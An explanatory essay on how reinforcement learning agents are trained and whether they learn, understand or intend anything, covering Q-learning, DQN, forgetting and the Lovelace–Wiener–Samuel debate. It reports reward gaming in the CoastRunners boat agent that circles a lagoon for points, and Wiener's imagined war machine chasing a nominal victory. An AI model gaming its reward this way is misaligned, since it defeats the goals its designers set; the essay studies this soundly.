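# Can an AI Built for One Task Understand or Intend Anything? What Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn

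## How a one-task agent is built and trained

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves at a task by trial and error. The program acts and receives a number, called the reward, that scores the result. A learning rule then adjusts the program to make actions with good results more frequent. Researchers have used this method to build strong players of backgammon, Atari video games, Go and StarCraft, and engineers apply it to robots, vehicles and drones. Many of these systems are one-task agents, each trained on a single task, such as one game, in one environment and for one reward. A famous example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which beat the professional Lee Sedol four games to one in Seoul in March 2016.

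People readily say that such a program learned the game, knows a good position when it sees one, or wants to win. Others attribute all of this to the designer, the person or team who chose the environment, the reward, the network and the learning rule. In the preface to his textbook *Learning to Play*, the computer scientist Aske Plaat (2026) recalls being taught as a student that computers, as deterministic machines, could never do anything new. He later worked on game programs and watched them behave in ways that nobody seemed to have programmed into them. Judging between the two views requires knowing what happens at each step of training, and the basic steps are simple enough to work through by hand.

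### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning divides a problem into an agent and an environment, which interact in discrete time steps. At each step the agent receives the state, a description of the current situation, and returns an action. The environment then moves to a new state, which depends on the old state, the action and often chance, and sends back a reward, a single number that can be positive, negative or zero. For chess the natural choice is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything before the end. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions. Researchers write it as π(a|s), the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. Training is a search for a policy that earns as much total reward as possible.

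Later rewards usually count for less in the total, which is called discounting. The designer picks a number γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ once more, so the total is R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts in full if the next action earns it, as 0.9 if it comes one action later, and as 0.81 if it comes two actions later.

In *Action control, forward models and expected rewards*, Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues (2021) warn that "agent", "environment", "learning" and "reward" are theoretical terms in reinforcement learning, which readers should not confuse with the everyday words. The agent is a formal entity in the specification of an algorithm and need not be a whole organism. The environment is the set of states the algorithm deals with, which may not correspond closely to anything in the physical world. A reward is a number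 used in a formula, and calling it a reward does not settle whether the agent wants anything.

Reward also differs from value. In *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, Haas explains the difference with a cup of coffee. Drinking the coffee is rewarding and grinding the beans is not, but grinding still has a high expected value because it is a necessary step toward drinking the coffee. The action value, or Q-value, makes this idea exact. Written Q(s, a), it is the agent's estimate of the total discounted reward that will follow if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. An agent with accurate action values can act well without looking ahead, by taking the action with the highest value in each state.

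It is hard to get accurate numbers from so little feedback. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) illustrates this by comparing reinforcement learning with supervised learning, the method behind most image classifiers. AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. During training, the learning procedure receives the correct label after each picture, and the program's answer doesn't affect which picture comes next. A reinforcement learning agent gets a score for the action it took but isn't told which action would have been best. Its action also helps determine which state it faces next, so a move that earns nothing may be the only way to reach a state where it can earn points.

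### Q-learning on three squares

Q-learning, which the computer scientist Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, handles delayed reward by using later estimates to correct earlier ones. Haas relays an example about weather forecasting. On Monday, a forecaster puts the chance of rain on Saturday at 90%. If her forecast for Saturday has dropped to 60% by Tuesday, she already has reason to lower Monday's estimate, without waiting until Saturday to see how wrong it was. Researchers call this temporal-difference learning because it uses the difference between estimates made at successive times.

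In Q-learning the estimates are action values. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives the reward R and arrives in state s′. The program computes an error:

error = R + γ·max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The first two terms make up the new estimate: the reward that has just come in, plus the discounted value of the best action available in the new state. The last term is the old estimate. The program then moves the old estimate a fraction α (alpha) of the way towards removing the error:

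Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α·error

In a simple example, three squares lie in a row, and the agent starts each run on the first. Moving right from the third square earns a reward of 1 and ends the run, and all other moves earn 0. All the values start at 0, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, and the agent moves right each time.

On the first run, the first two moves change nothing, because they earn no reward and lead to squares whose values are still 0. The third move earns 1 and ends the run, so there is no future value to add. The error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the value of "right" on square three rises by half of that, to 0.5. On the second run, the move from square two leads to a square whose best action now has a value of 0.5. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, and the value of "right" on square two becomes 0.225. On the third run, the error on square one is 0.9 × 0.225 = 0.2025, and the value of "right"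 there becomes half of that, about 0.101.

| Value of "right" | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After run 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After run 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| After run 3 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| After run 10 | 0.766 | 0.890 | 0.999 |
| In the limit | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

The runs produced these numbers from the reward of 1, the two constants, the starting zeros and the update rule, all of which the designer supplied. A reader can work out the limits γ², γ and 1 by hand in advance because the example is tiny and entirely visible. The program has no map of the row of squares and approaches the same values using one move at a time.

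Butlin describes the effect as credit passing back through the sequence of actions that led to a reward, and he points out that it can lead a system to choose an action with a smaller immediate reward. The three squares also show this if the first square has a side exit that ends the run at once and gives a reward of 0.5. After three full runs to the right, the value of "right" on square one is only 0.101, well below 0.5. After six it is 0.532, so an agent that follows its estimates will now go right instead of taking the exit.

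It gets that far only if it keeps trying the longer route while that route still looks worse. If an agent tries the exit first and always takes the action with the highest current estimate, it will keep taking the exit forever. Designers therefore add exploration, which means that the program picks an action at random on a small share of steps, say one in ten. Mathematicians have proved that Q-learning with a table of values converges on the correct values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and α shrinks at a suitable rate.

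### DQN, the Atari player

A table with an entry for each state and action works for three squares, but backgammon has about 10²⁰ positions, and a video game screen has far more possible pictures. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, which is in effect a long formula with many adjustable numbers called weights. The network takes in a state and outputs a value for each action. After an error, the learning rule shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. Because all states share the same weights, the network gives usable values for screens that never came up in training, but a correction for one screen also changes the output for others.

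The standard historical example is DQN (Deep Q-Network), which Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2015 and which reached human-level scores on many Atari 2600 games. Plaat traces the approach to 2013 and recalls that most people who worked on game programs then thought neural networks were too slow and inaccurate to be useful. DQN's observations are the pixel values of the screen, its actions are those of a human player with a joystick, and its reward is the game score. It learns using the Q-learning error given above, but it also stores recent experience in a memory and trains on a shuffled mixture of it instead of taking each moment in order.

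DeepMind used the same design for every game but trained a new network on each. Butlin notes that DQN loses its ability to play one game when it trains on another. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues at DeepMind measured this loss in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016). They randomly chose sets of ten games from those that DQN plays at human level or above. Their agent trained on one game for a long stretch, then on another, sometimes returning to an earlier game, and they periodically tested it on all ten. They capped each game's score at 1, which meant human-level play, so the highest possible total was 10. With ordinary DQN-style training, the total stayed below 1, and the agent never learned to play more than one game.

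A network forgets its first game because learning the second changes weights that the first depends on, and the ordinary learning rule does nothing to protect them. Kirkpatrick and colleagues addressed this with elastic weight consolidation, which estimates how much each weight matters to an old game and penalises changes to it in proportion. With this method, a single network learned several games in turn, though it also had a component that identified which game was being played and a small number of parameters reserved for each game.

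This kind of forgetting is still a problem in 2026, even between tasks more alike than two Atari games. Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated cars to park in four layouts that differed only in the angle of the parking spaces, with 500,000 steps of training on each. Two of the three algorithms lost most of their skill at perpendicular parking once training moved on to spaces at 25 degrees. The third kept its skill until about step 1.25 million. It trained from a store of its last million experiences, and its decline began after examples of perpendicular parking had started to drop out of that store. Elastic weight consolidation helped only a little. At best, it improved one agent's score from −0.904 to −0.764, where 0 means no forgetting.

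The same team then drew one of the four layouts at random for each attempt. All three algorithms now did about as well on each layout as agents that had trained on that layout alone, so the networks could evidently hold four policies at once. In a case like this, the order in which the designer presents the experience limits the agent to one task.

### Agents with a model, and frozen agents

DQN is a model-free agent. It estimates how much reward each action will bring, but no part of it is trained to predict the next screen. A model-based agent has a world model, which predicts the next state and the reward from the current state and an action. The agent can use these predictions to plan, by comparing the likely outcomes of several actions before choosing one, or to generate artificial experience for training its policy.

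In the three-square example, the model-free agent needed three runs to change the value on square one. A model-based agent could record during its first run that moving right leads from square one to square two, from square two to square three, and from square three to a reward of 1. Without taking another real step, it could then repeat the Q-learning update on simulated moves until the values were close to 0.81, 0.9 and 1.

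*ARROW* (Alyahya, Al Siyabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent system of this type, also called ARROW, which builds on an earlier agent named DreamerV3. Its world model compresses each screen into an internal state and predicts how a given action will change that state and what reward will follow. The policy trains entirely on runs that the world model simulates, and real play is used to keep the model accurate. DreamerV3 keeps only recent experience in memory, while ARROW uses half of the same amount of memory for a random sample of all its experience so far. Alyahya and colleagues trained ARROW on six Atari games one after another, and it forgot substantially less than DreamerV3.

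A world model does not by itself prevent forgetting. One of the three agents Nolle and colleagues tested, Drama, was model-based, and it forgot perpendicular parking as readily as the model-free agent that stored no old experience. A learned world model is also a network, so new data can overwrite what it has learned. A model can also be programmed instead of learned. AlphaGo searches through possible continuations of a game, and its programmers supplied the rules that determine which position follows from each move.

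Training of either kind continues until the designer stops it. After that, the agent is usually frozen, meaning that it still receives states and returns actions, but its weights no longer change. A frozen agent that has lost a thousand games in the same way will lose the next one that way too, unless its choices are partly random. Researchers also pause learning to measure it, so the published scores of a learning agent are often those of a series of frozen versions. Nolle and colleagues tested the current policy on 30 parking attempts every 10,000 steps, and Kirkpatrick and colleagues had their agent play all ten games without training on them.

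### What the designer supplies and what training supplies

It is now possible to say who or what contributes each part of a one-task agent.

| Part | Source | In the case of DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | Designer | Pixels of the game screen |
| Actions | Designer | Moves of the joystick and button |
| Reward | Designer | Changes in the game score |
| Network | Designer | Number, type and size of the layers |
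| Learning rule | Designer | Q-learning with a memory of past play |
| Stopping point | Designer | A set amount of play on each game |
| Weights | Training run | Well over a million numbers |

Designers shape the training more than the phrase "trial and error" suggests. Haas describes the reward as the researcher's way of communicating what the agent should achieve, and getting it right can take several attempts. For the parking study, Nolle and colleagues adjusted the reward by hand until it suited perpendicular parking, and they found the settings of their three algorithms by random search. All three algorithms then fell short at parallel parking. One levelled off at a success rate of about 60% even with twice the training, and no change of settings brought it to 100%, so the team had to change the reward. In the six games that Alyahya and colleagues used, the rewards differed in size by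 a factor of up to a thousand, and results were worse in the games with small rewards until the team rescaled each game's reward by a fixed amount.

The learning rule can also change what an agent does, even when the environment and the reward stay the same. In a familiar textbook exercise, an agent crosses a grid along the edge of a cliff. It loses 1 point for each step and 100 for a fall, which sends it back to the start, and one move in ten is random. With Q-learning, the agent learns the shortest path, right along the edge, and a random move occasionally sends it over. Sarsa, a closely related rule, computes its error from the action the agent actually takes next, while Q-learning uses the best available action. Sarsa's estimates therefore include the effect of random moves, and the agent learns a longer path away from the edge.

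The designer does not supply the weights. They typically start as small random numbers, and training changes them repeatedly in response to what happens when the agent acts. The three-square example had only three values, so the reader could check each one. No one at DeepMind chose DQN's final weights or could have written them down beforehand. Those weights store the policy, so any claim that the agent knows, means or aims at something must be at least partly about them.

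### Intentionality, intention and understanding

In philosophy, intentionality is the property of being about something, which a map of Paris has and a pebble lacks. An intention is the aim with which an agent acts, as opposed to the side effects of its action. Intentionality is broader than intention, because every intention is about the result aimed at, but a belief that it rained yesterday is also about something and involves no aim. Understanding a subject means grasping how its parts depend on one another, which goes beyond succeeding at a task.

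## What it means to say that a machine learned something

DQN plays at random when training begins and far better by the end. Whether this counts as learning depends on the definition. Lövdén, Hansson and Voits (2026), in *Learning*, cite an earlier review that lists more than 50 definitions from psychology, neuroscience, behavioural ecology and computer science. They add that attempts to define learning have been abandoned in several handbooks on the subject.

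### Performance, behaviour, reward and knowledge

*Is Machine Learning Real Learning?* (Kodelja, 2019) discusses a definition of learning that computer scientists often use, from Tom Mitchell's 1997 textbook *Machine Learning*. Under this definition, a program learns from experience E if its results on a class of tasks T, measured by P, improve with E. In Mitchell's example, T is playing checkers, P is the ability to win, and E is a series of games that the program plays against itself. DQN easily meets the definition, with one Atari game as T, the score as P and its own play as E.

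Under this definition, a program learns only relative to a task and a measure. Scott (1983), in *Learning*, gives the example of Arthur Samuel's 1950s checkers program, which got worse at beating strong opponents when it trained against weak ones. It had learned only if P is wins against weak players rather than strong ones.

Scott was criticizing an older definition by Herbert Simon, which counts any change that lets a system do a task better the next time as learning. Scott objects that a new blade makes a razor shave better, but nobody thinks that changing the blade is learning. He also points out that readers of his paper learn he was born on a Tuesday, though it is hard to think of a task that this helps with. Mitchell's definition rules out the razor by requiring that improvement come from experience, but it still allows other odd cases. In lecture notes on Mitchell's book, Riddle (1999)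 observes that a database would qualify, because it answers queries better after its users have updated the entries.

Some psychologists define learning functionally, as a change in behaviour caused by regularities in the environment, whether or not the behaviour improves. Jan De Houwer and his colleagues first proposed this definition for living organisms, and *Learning in Individual Organisms, Genes, Machines, and Groups* (De Houwer and Hughes, 2023) extended it to other systems. A regularity is anything more than one stimulus at one moment, such as a repeated sound or a lever press that brings food. Jumping at a single loud bang is therefore not learning. When babies lose their grip reflex as they get older, this is learning if repeated touching of the palm caused the loss, but not if the brain's maturation did.

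The definition leaves out whatever happens inside the system. De Houwer explains in the Association for Psychological Science's *A Broader Definition of Learning Could Help Stimulate Interdisciplinary Research* that different systems probably store information in different ways, which makes storage a poor basis for comparing them. The definition depends instead on the cause of the change, which is easy to test in a machine. One agent trains with the true game score, while an identical agent receives the same number of points at random moments. If only the first agent comes to play well, the link between actions and score caused the change.

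The functional definition has more trouble with learning that doesn't show in behaviour. In 1930, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik let rats explore a maze with no food in it. The rats improved little until food appeared at the end, and then they quickly did as well as rats that had found food there all along. Defenders of the functional definition answer that the exploring caused the later change after a delay. That is true, but it means that nobody could say the rats had learned anything until the food arrived. Lövdén and colleagues therefore include both inner change and behaviour in their definition, under which a system learns when processing information from its environment changes it, altering both what it could do and how it reacts to that information. They avoid the word "experience" because it suggests awareness, which few people would say a computer has.

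Research on animals also produced a narrower idea, the closest ancestor of reinforcement learning. In the 1890s, Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes that opened when the cat pulled a loop or pressed a lever. At first the cats scratched and pushed at everything and got out by accident, but over many trials they escaped faster. Under Thorndike's law of effect, an animal becomes more likely to repeat an action in a situation where that action brought satisfaction, and less likely to repeat one that brought discomfort. B. F. Skinner later dropped satisfaction from the account and defined a reinforcer as any consequence that makes the behaviour before it more frequent, whatever the animal feels.

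The law of effect describes only one way of learning, since people also learn by being told things. Q-learning agents fit Skinner's version of the law by design. They may also resemble animals in more than behaviour. Haas describes work from the mid-1990s showing that temporal-difference learning closely matches the firing of dopamine neurons, which respond when things turn out better or worse than expected.

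Philosophers of education mostly treat learning as the acquisition of knowledge, so whether a trained agent has learned anything depends on what knowledge requires. Scott requires fairly little, defining learning as any process in which a system builds a representation of its past interactions with the environment that it can later retrieve and use. Facts and rules of inference that the designer supplied do not count. DQN's weights seem to meet this definition, since play shaped them and the program uses them at every step. At the other extreme, Kodelja discusses a standard for "real learning", taken from mathematics, that DQN does not meet in any respect. Under this standard, a learner has really learned a function only if it understands the function's definition, can give its value for every number, and can prove those values correct.

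Kodelja concludes that machine learning is real learning at the level of animals and of simpler human learning. He starts from the most basic version of Samuel's program, which stored board positions with their scores. If that is as real as human rote learning, he reasons, more advanced methods must be real learning too. The weak point is the comparison with rote learning. Kodelja himself cites the philosopher D. W. Hamlyn, who held that even human rote learning requires understanding what is going on, and anyone who agrees with Hamlyn will reject the comparison.

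### Learning to, learning that and learning why

"The agent learned the maze" can mean that it learned to reach the exit. It can also mean that the agent learned a fact, such as that the left passage leads out, or that it learned why going left works, such as that rocks block a shorter passage on the right. People easily shift from one of these claims to another, though usually the only evidence is that the agent reaches the exit.

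An agent can learn to do something without learning the facts that make it work. The Q-learning agent on the three squares ends up with values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1 for moving right. It would learn the same values in an environment where moving right from any square ended the run at once and gave a reward of 0.81, 0.9 or 1, depending on the square. Since the values would be the same whether or not square one leads to square two, the agent cannot have learned that it does. At most it has learned that moving right from square one is worth about 0.81, and even this assumes that a stored number can be a belief.

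Conversely, after its first run, a model-based agent can have stored the layout of the squares but not yet formed the habit of going right, much like Tolman and Honzik's rats before the food arrived.

Learning that something is so also requires less than knowing it. Kodelja, following the philosopher Israel Scheffler, holds that a person who has learned that Q believes Q, but knows it only if Q is true and the person has adequate evidence. Pupils who were taught from an old textbook that Pluto is the ninth planet did learn it, although it is no longer correct.

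Learning why something works requires still more. Many schoolchildren learn to divide by a fraction by turning it upside down and multiplying. They get the right answers and can state the rule, but few can explain why it works. Thorndike thought his cats also learned to escape without understanding the latch, because their escape times fell gradually. He would have expected a sudden drop if a cat had worked it out. Kasirzadeh and McGeer, in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, raise the same doubt about a program that improves at a game. Its score could rise because it grasps why one strategy beats another, or only because it is adjusting its actions to the rewards.

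### Five machines in one maze

Suppose a maze has a fork near the start. The right-hand passage would be the shorter way out, but rocks block its entrance, so the best route is to the left. Five machines can all walk this route without a mistake. Each observes only which square it is on, so none of them can see the rocks.

The first machine is a hand-written program, a list of turns from a programmer who knew the maze. The second is a planner, which has a map with the rocks marked on it and calculates the shortest open route before it moves. The third was trained by reward, using Q-learning with the same constants as on the three squares, and is still learning. The fourth is a frozen copy of the third. The fifth is an imitating network, trained on a list of squares and the moves that the reward-trained agent makes on them. It received no reward and took no steps in the maze during training.

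| Machine | Did it get better with experience? | Did the results of its own moves change its behaviour? | Source of the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written program | No | No | The programmer |
| Planner | No | No | Calculation from the map |
| Imitating network | Yes, in training | No | Examples of another agent's moves |
| Reward-trained agent | Yes | Yes | Its own trials |
| Frozen agent | Only before freezing | Only before freezing | Its own earlier trials |

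The hand-written program did not learn under any of the definitions. The planner's case is less clear. Its first run is as good as its hundredth, and the designer supplied the map, so by Scott's definition it did not learn the map. But Scott also admits that reasoning and learning are hard to separate. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates leads a slave boy to a case of Pythagoras' theorem by asking questions, and most people would say that the boy learned it. If the planner reads its map as fresh input on each run and saves the route, one could argue that it learns the route. Unlike the other four, the planner plainly has a record that rocks block the right passage, which is the reason for going left, but it did not have to learn this.

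The imitating network learned by both Mitchell's definition and the functional one, because a regular pairing of squares with moves changed its output. Its learning does not fit the law of effect, since none of its own moves had consequences during training. It learned to make certain turns, but its examples held no information about what those turns are worth. If the examples came only from the usual route, it also has no examples to guide it in a side passage, which the reward-trained agent may have explored.

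If the rocks are moved from the right passage to the left, only the reward-trained agent that is still learning adapts on its own. The hand-written program, the imitating network and the frozen agent walk into the rocks indefinitely, and so does the planner until someone gives it a new map. The learning agent walks into them too, but each bump earns no reward and leaves it at the fork, so its new estimate for "left" is 0.9 times the current value. With α = 0.5, the value moves halfway to that estimate, a drop of 5%. After three bumps it is about 86% of its original value. The value of "right" was 90% of that original value, because a bump on the right used to delay the agent by one step before it went left. The agent therefore tries the right passage next, though it still has to learn the rest of that route by trial and error.

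Until it was frozen, the frozen agent learned exactly what the reward-trained agent did. It is no longer learning, because learning is a process and not the result of one, as Lövdén and colleagues stress. The same distinction applies to a copy of the agent. The copy walks the maze perfectly from its first second, but it learned nothing from being copied. Scott considers such copying a great advantage of machines over human experts, and adds that only learning can create the knowledge in the first place.

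### Dispositions, habits and skills

Kasirzadeh and McGeer argue that the hand-written program and the reward-trained agent have different kinds of property, even though they behave alike until the rocks move. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. A glass is fragile even if it never breaks, and it did nothing to become fragile. A dog, by contrast, acquires the ability to sit on command through practice and feedback, and will lose it without continued training. They liken rule-based programs to the glass. A rule-based chess program that keeps losing to one strategy will not adapt, because its rules are fixed, like the structure of the glass. A reinforcement learning system has to act and receive feedback to become good at anything, so they credit it with abilities of its own.

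Kasirzadeh and McGeer divide abilities into habits and skills, following the philosopher Gilbert Ryle in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Tying shoelaces is a habit because each performance repeats the ones before. Mountaineering is a skill because the climber watches for trouble, adjusts to conditions that no routine covers, and changes with each climb. In Ryle's words, "The agent is still learning". Kasirzadeh and McGeer think that simple agents, such as those that solve small mazes or balance a pole, have something like habits, while a Go program has something closer to a skill. They call these abilities "blended" because, unlike human abilities, they can be copied in full, do not fade without practice, and can collapse under small changes that would not trouble a person.

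The argument works well for an agent in training but is much weaker for a frozen one. A frozen agent does not adapt either, so if the chess program belongs with the glass for that reason, so does the frozen agent. Its history of practice is a real difference, but Kasirzadeh and McGeer accept that an exact physical duplicate of a trained animal would have the animal's abilities without having practised. The main remaining contrast with glass is upkeep, which a frozen agent does not need. Agents that keep training do lose old abilities, as the parking and Atari experiments showed, but because of new training rather than disuse.

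Even an agent that is still learning meets only part of Ryle's description of skill. Its earlier attempts change its later ones, but a skilled person also applies standards and tries to get things right. Kasirzadeh and McGeer leave open whether advanced systems could come to respond to reasons in this way, and think the difference is plausibly one of degree.

### McDermott's warning

Much of this trouble comes from names. A programmer who calls a procedure UNDERSTAND may come to believe that it understands, although the name is no evidence that it does. *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (McDermott, 1976) called such labels "wishful mnemonics", and Envisioning's glossary entry *Wishful Mnemonics* gives GOAL, BELIEVE and KNOW as further examples. McDermott's remedy was to rename the procedure with a meaningless label such as G0034 and see whether anyone could still be convinced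 that it did what the old name described.

"Learning" holds up better under this renaming than most such words. If the Q-learning update in the maze agent were called G0034, the agent would still have reached the exit more often after its trials, and the link between its moves and the reward would still be the cause. Mitchell's definition specifies what has to happen and how to check it, so a researcher is justified in using the word in that sense. Samuel was similarly careful in 1959 when, as Kodelja quotes him, he wrote of programming a computer to behave in a way that people would describe as learning if a human or an animal did it. The better-known line about computers that learn "without being explicitly programmed" does not appear in the article that writers usually cite for it.

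Scott considered making "learning" a purely technical term but decided against it. He thought that a word which has survived so long in ordinary speech probably refers to something real, and that researchers would do better to find out what it is. A technical definition can also mislead readers, who tend to supply the ordinary meaning. If the maze agent has learned in Mitchell's sense, it now does better at reaching the exit, but it doesn't follow that the agent knows where the exit is.

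## Whose behaviour it is, the designer's or the system's

The maze agent learned its route, in that the results of its own moves changed what it does at the fork. A sceptic can accept this and still call the route the designer's work, because the designer chose the maze, the reward and the update rule that led to it. People have argued about this since the first design for a general-purpose computer. They often misunderstand each other, because behaviour can be a designer's in four different senses.

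### Four senses of "the designer's"

In the weakest sense, a system's behaviour is the designer's because the designer's choices caused it. The designer may also have foreseen or wanted the behaviour. Finally, the system may act for the designer's reasons, meaning that the designer had grounds for this action in this situation and built the system to act on them.

All four hold for the hand-written maze program. Its programmer knew about the rocks, wrote "left" because of them, and wanted and expected the program to turn left. Nobody foresees the digits when a pocket calculator multiplies two ten-digit numbers, but its programmer wanted the correct product and can justify every step that leads to it. In the cliff exercise, a designer who makes one move in ten random expects the agent to fall now and then, but doesn't want it to.

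With trained agents the gap can be wider. In the second game of the Seoul match, AlphaGo played move 37 on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee Sedol's stones. Professionals rarely play there so early, because it lets the opponent take secure territory along the side. Commentators wondered at first whether the move was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game. DeepMind had trained one of AlphaGo's networks on about 30 million positions from human games to predict strong players' moves. David Silver, who led the project, later found that this network had put the chance of a human choosing move 37 at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo's search still rated the move best. Nobody at DeepMind foresaw it, and nobody there played Go well enough to recommend it. The team wanted moves that would help AlphaGo win, but had no grounds for preferring this one.

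Designers are not always as pleased with their system's behaviour as AlphaGo's were with Move 37. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI, describes an agent trained to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing video game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course and none for progress. The researchers used the score as the reward because they assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average the agent scored about 20% more than human players.

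| Behaviour | Caused by the designer's choices | Foreseen | Wanted | Done for the designer's reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written program turns left | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Calculator gives a long product | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cliff agent falls while exploring | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| AlphaGo plays move 37 | Yes | No | Only as a winning move | No |
| Boat circles in the lagoon | Yes | No | No | No |

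The causal column has the same entry in every row, so the fact that a designer caused some behaviour doesn't distinguish a calculator from AlphaGo, but the last column does. AlphaGo's designers can justify each adjustment that training made to the weights, but the same justification covers the adjustments that led to its bad moves. It therefore supports the way AlphaGo learned Go without giving a reason for move 37.

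### Lovelace, Turing, Wiener and Samuel

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. She also argued that it could solve a formula nobody had ever worked out, as long as somebody knew the series of operations. One of her examples is the motion of the moon, where astronomers' calculations of about 295 coefficients agreed exactly on only 101. Like the calculator in the table, her engine would produce results that nobody foresees through steps that somebody can justify.

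Turing (1950) replied to Lovelace twice. He answered the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise by saying that machines often surprised him, largely because he calculated in a hurry and got his expectations wrong. He thought the claim rested on the false assumption that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences. This reply shows only that a machine's behaviour can be unforeseen. Turing expected his critics to credit the surprise to his own mind and not to the machine, and their objection has some force because he attributed his surprises to his own careless arithmetic.

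Turing's other reply concerns machines that learn. He proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it, partly through signals of reward and punishment. Like Skinner, he defined these by their effect on behaviour, without assuming any feelings. The teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside the machine, whereas a programmer in ordinary computing tries to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. Turing therefore found it strange to insist that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do. This is a better answer to Lovelace because it bears on whether anyone has reasons for the machine's particular steps.

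Turing also asked how such machines could learn if their rules already determine how they will react whatever happens to them. He answered that learning changes only lesser rules, which are valid temporarily, and he compared the arrangement to the Constitution of the United States. In Q-learning, for example, the update formula stays the same while the action values change.

Arthur Samuel's checkers program was a real example of this dispute. Samuel reported in 1959 that the program looked a few moves ahead, scored each resulting position, and picked its move on the assumption that the opponent would always make the reply that was worst for the program. The score was a weighted sum of board features. Samuel supplied a list of features that might matter, some of them redundant, and left the program to learn how much each one counted and whether it counted for or against. He refused to give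 it standard openings. It could learn to play better than Samuel after eight to ten hours of machine play.

Samuel fixed the sign of one feature himself, so that the program always treated having more pieces than its opponent as good. He wrote that with the sign reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces, and learning would only make it better at that. He described the sign as one of the instructions that define the machine's task.

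In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) used the same program to argue against the popular view that nothing can come out of a machine which has not been put into it. He accepted that the program's list of features was rigid. But it could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours, its tactics were often unforeseen, and its opponents found originality even in the way it weighted its strategy. He concluded that it was no longer fully under its maker's control. Wiener thought that people might in principle come to understand any machine they build, but perhaps only long after it has acted. He imagined a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may sacrifice national survival for "a nominal victory on points". The boat in the lagoon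 did something similar in a video game 56 years later.

Samuel replied in *Science* that September. In passages reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine has no will and that, apart from occasional malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". In his view, any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer specified. He wrote that anyone who disagreed had to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and human actions are as mechanical as the machine's.

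The two men agreed about what the program did, and their claims are mostly compatible because Wiener was writing about foresight and control, and Samuel about where the program's purpose came from. The give-away example supports Samuel, since changing one sign directs the whole learned skill toward the opposite goal. But his phrase "subsidiary intentions" is too broad, because it applies both to a step the programmer could have justified and to a weighting the programmer could not have found. In comments on an earlier paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) still held that the danger lies in machines that embody our own shortcomings, not in any will of theirs. He was quoting what Wiener had written in the early 1950s. On this view, the boat's circling belongs to the people who chose the reward, as their mistake.

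Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, turned Lovelace's remark into a test. Roughly, a system passes if it produces something and its human architect cannot explain how. This requires more than surprise, since Turing could have explained his surprises by checking his sums. But it is hard to say how much explanation is enough. AlphaGo's designers can explain move 37 by describing the networks and the search, but they cannot say what in the weights made that point look good. Mark Riedl, who later proposed a revised version, objected that the original test has no clear or measurable parameters, as R&D World reported. The result also depends on what the architect knows. If better tools let the designers trace move 37 through the network, AlphaGo would stop passing, although neither the program nor the move would have changed.

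### The argument, premise by premise

The case for crediting the designer with everything can be put in four lines:

1. The designer fixes the reward, the environment and the learning rule.
2. Together with chance, these fix the policy.
3. What another's choices fix belongs to that other.
4. Therefore, the behaviour is the designer's.

The claim that the designer fixes the reward, the environment and the learning rule is roughly right, but designers also use a lot of other people's work. Other companies wrote the Atari games on which DeepMind trained DQN, and AlphaGo's 30 million positions came from thousands of people who did not know they were helping to build it. A reward also carries little information about how to earn it. Turing observed that if a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of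 rewards and punishments given. A game of Go produces one win or loss for some two hundred moves, so the designers' reward could not have specified any of those moves.

People no longer have to write even the learning rule by hand. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at DeepMind (2025) replaced the hand-written rule with a neural network whose output sets the targets towards which an agent adjusts its policy and predictions. They trained this network on the experience of many agents in many environments, adjusting it to increase the agents' reward. The rule learned from 57 Atari games beat the best hand-written rules on those games and also worked well on games not used in the search. The researchers still chose the games, the measure of success and the procedure that adjusted the rule. These choices caused the learning rule, much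 as earlier designers' choices had caused the weights, but the researchers did not write the rule and had to study it to find out how it worked.

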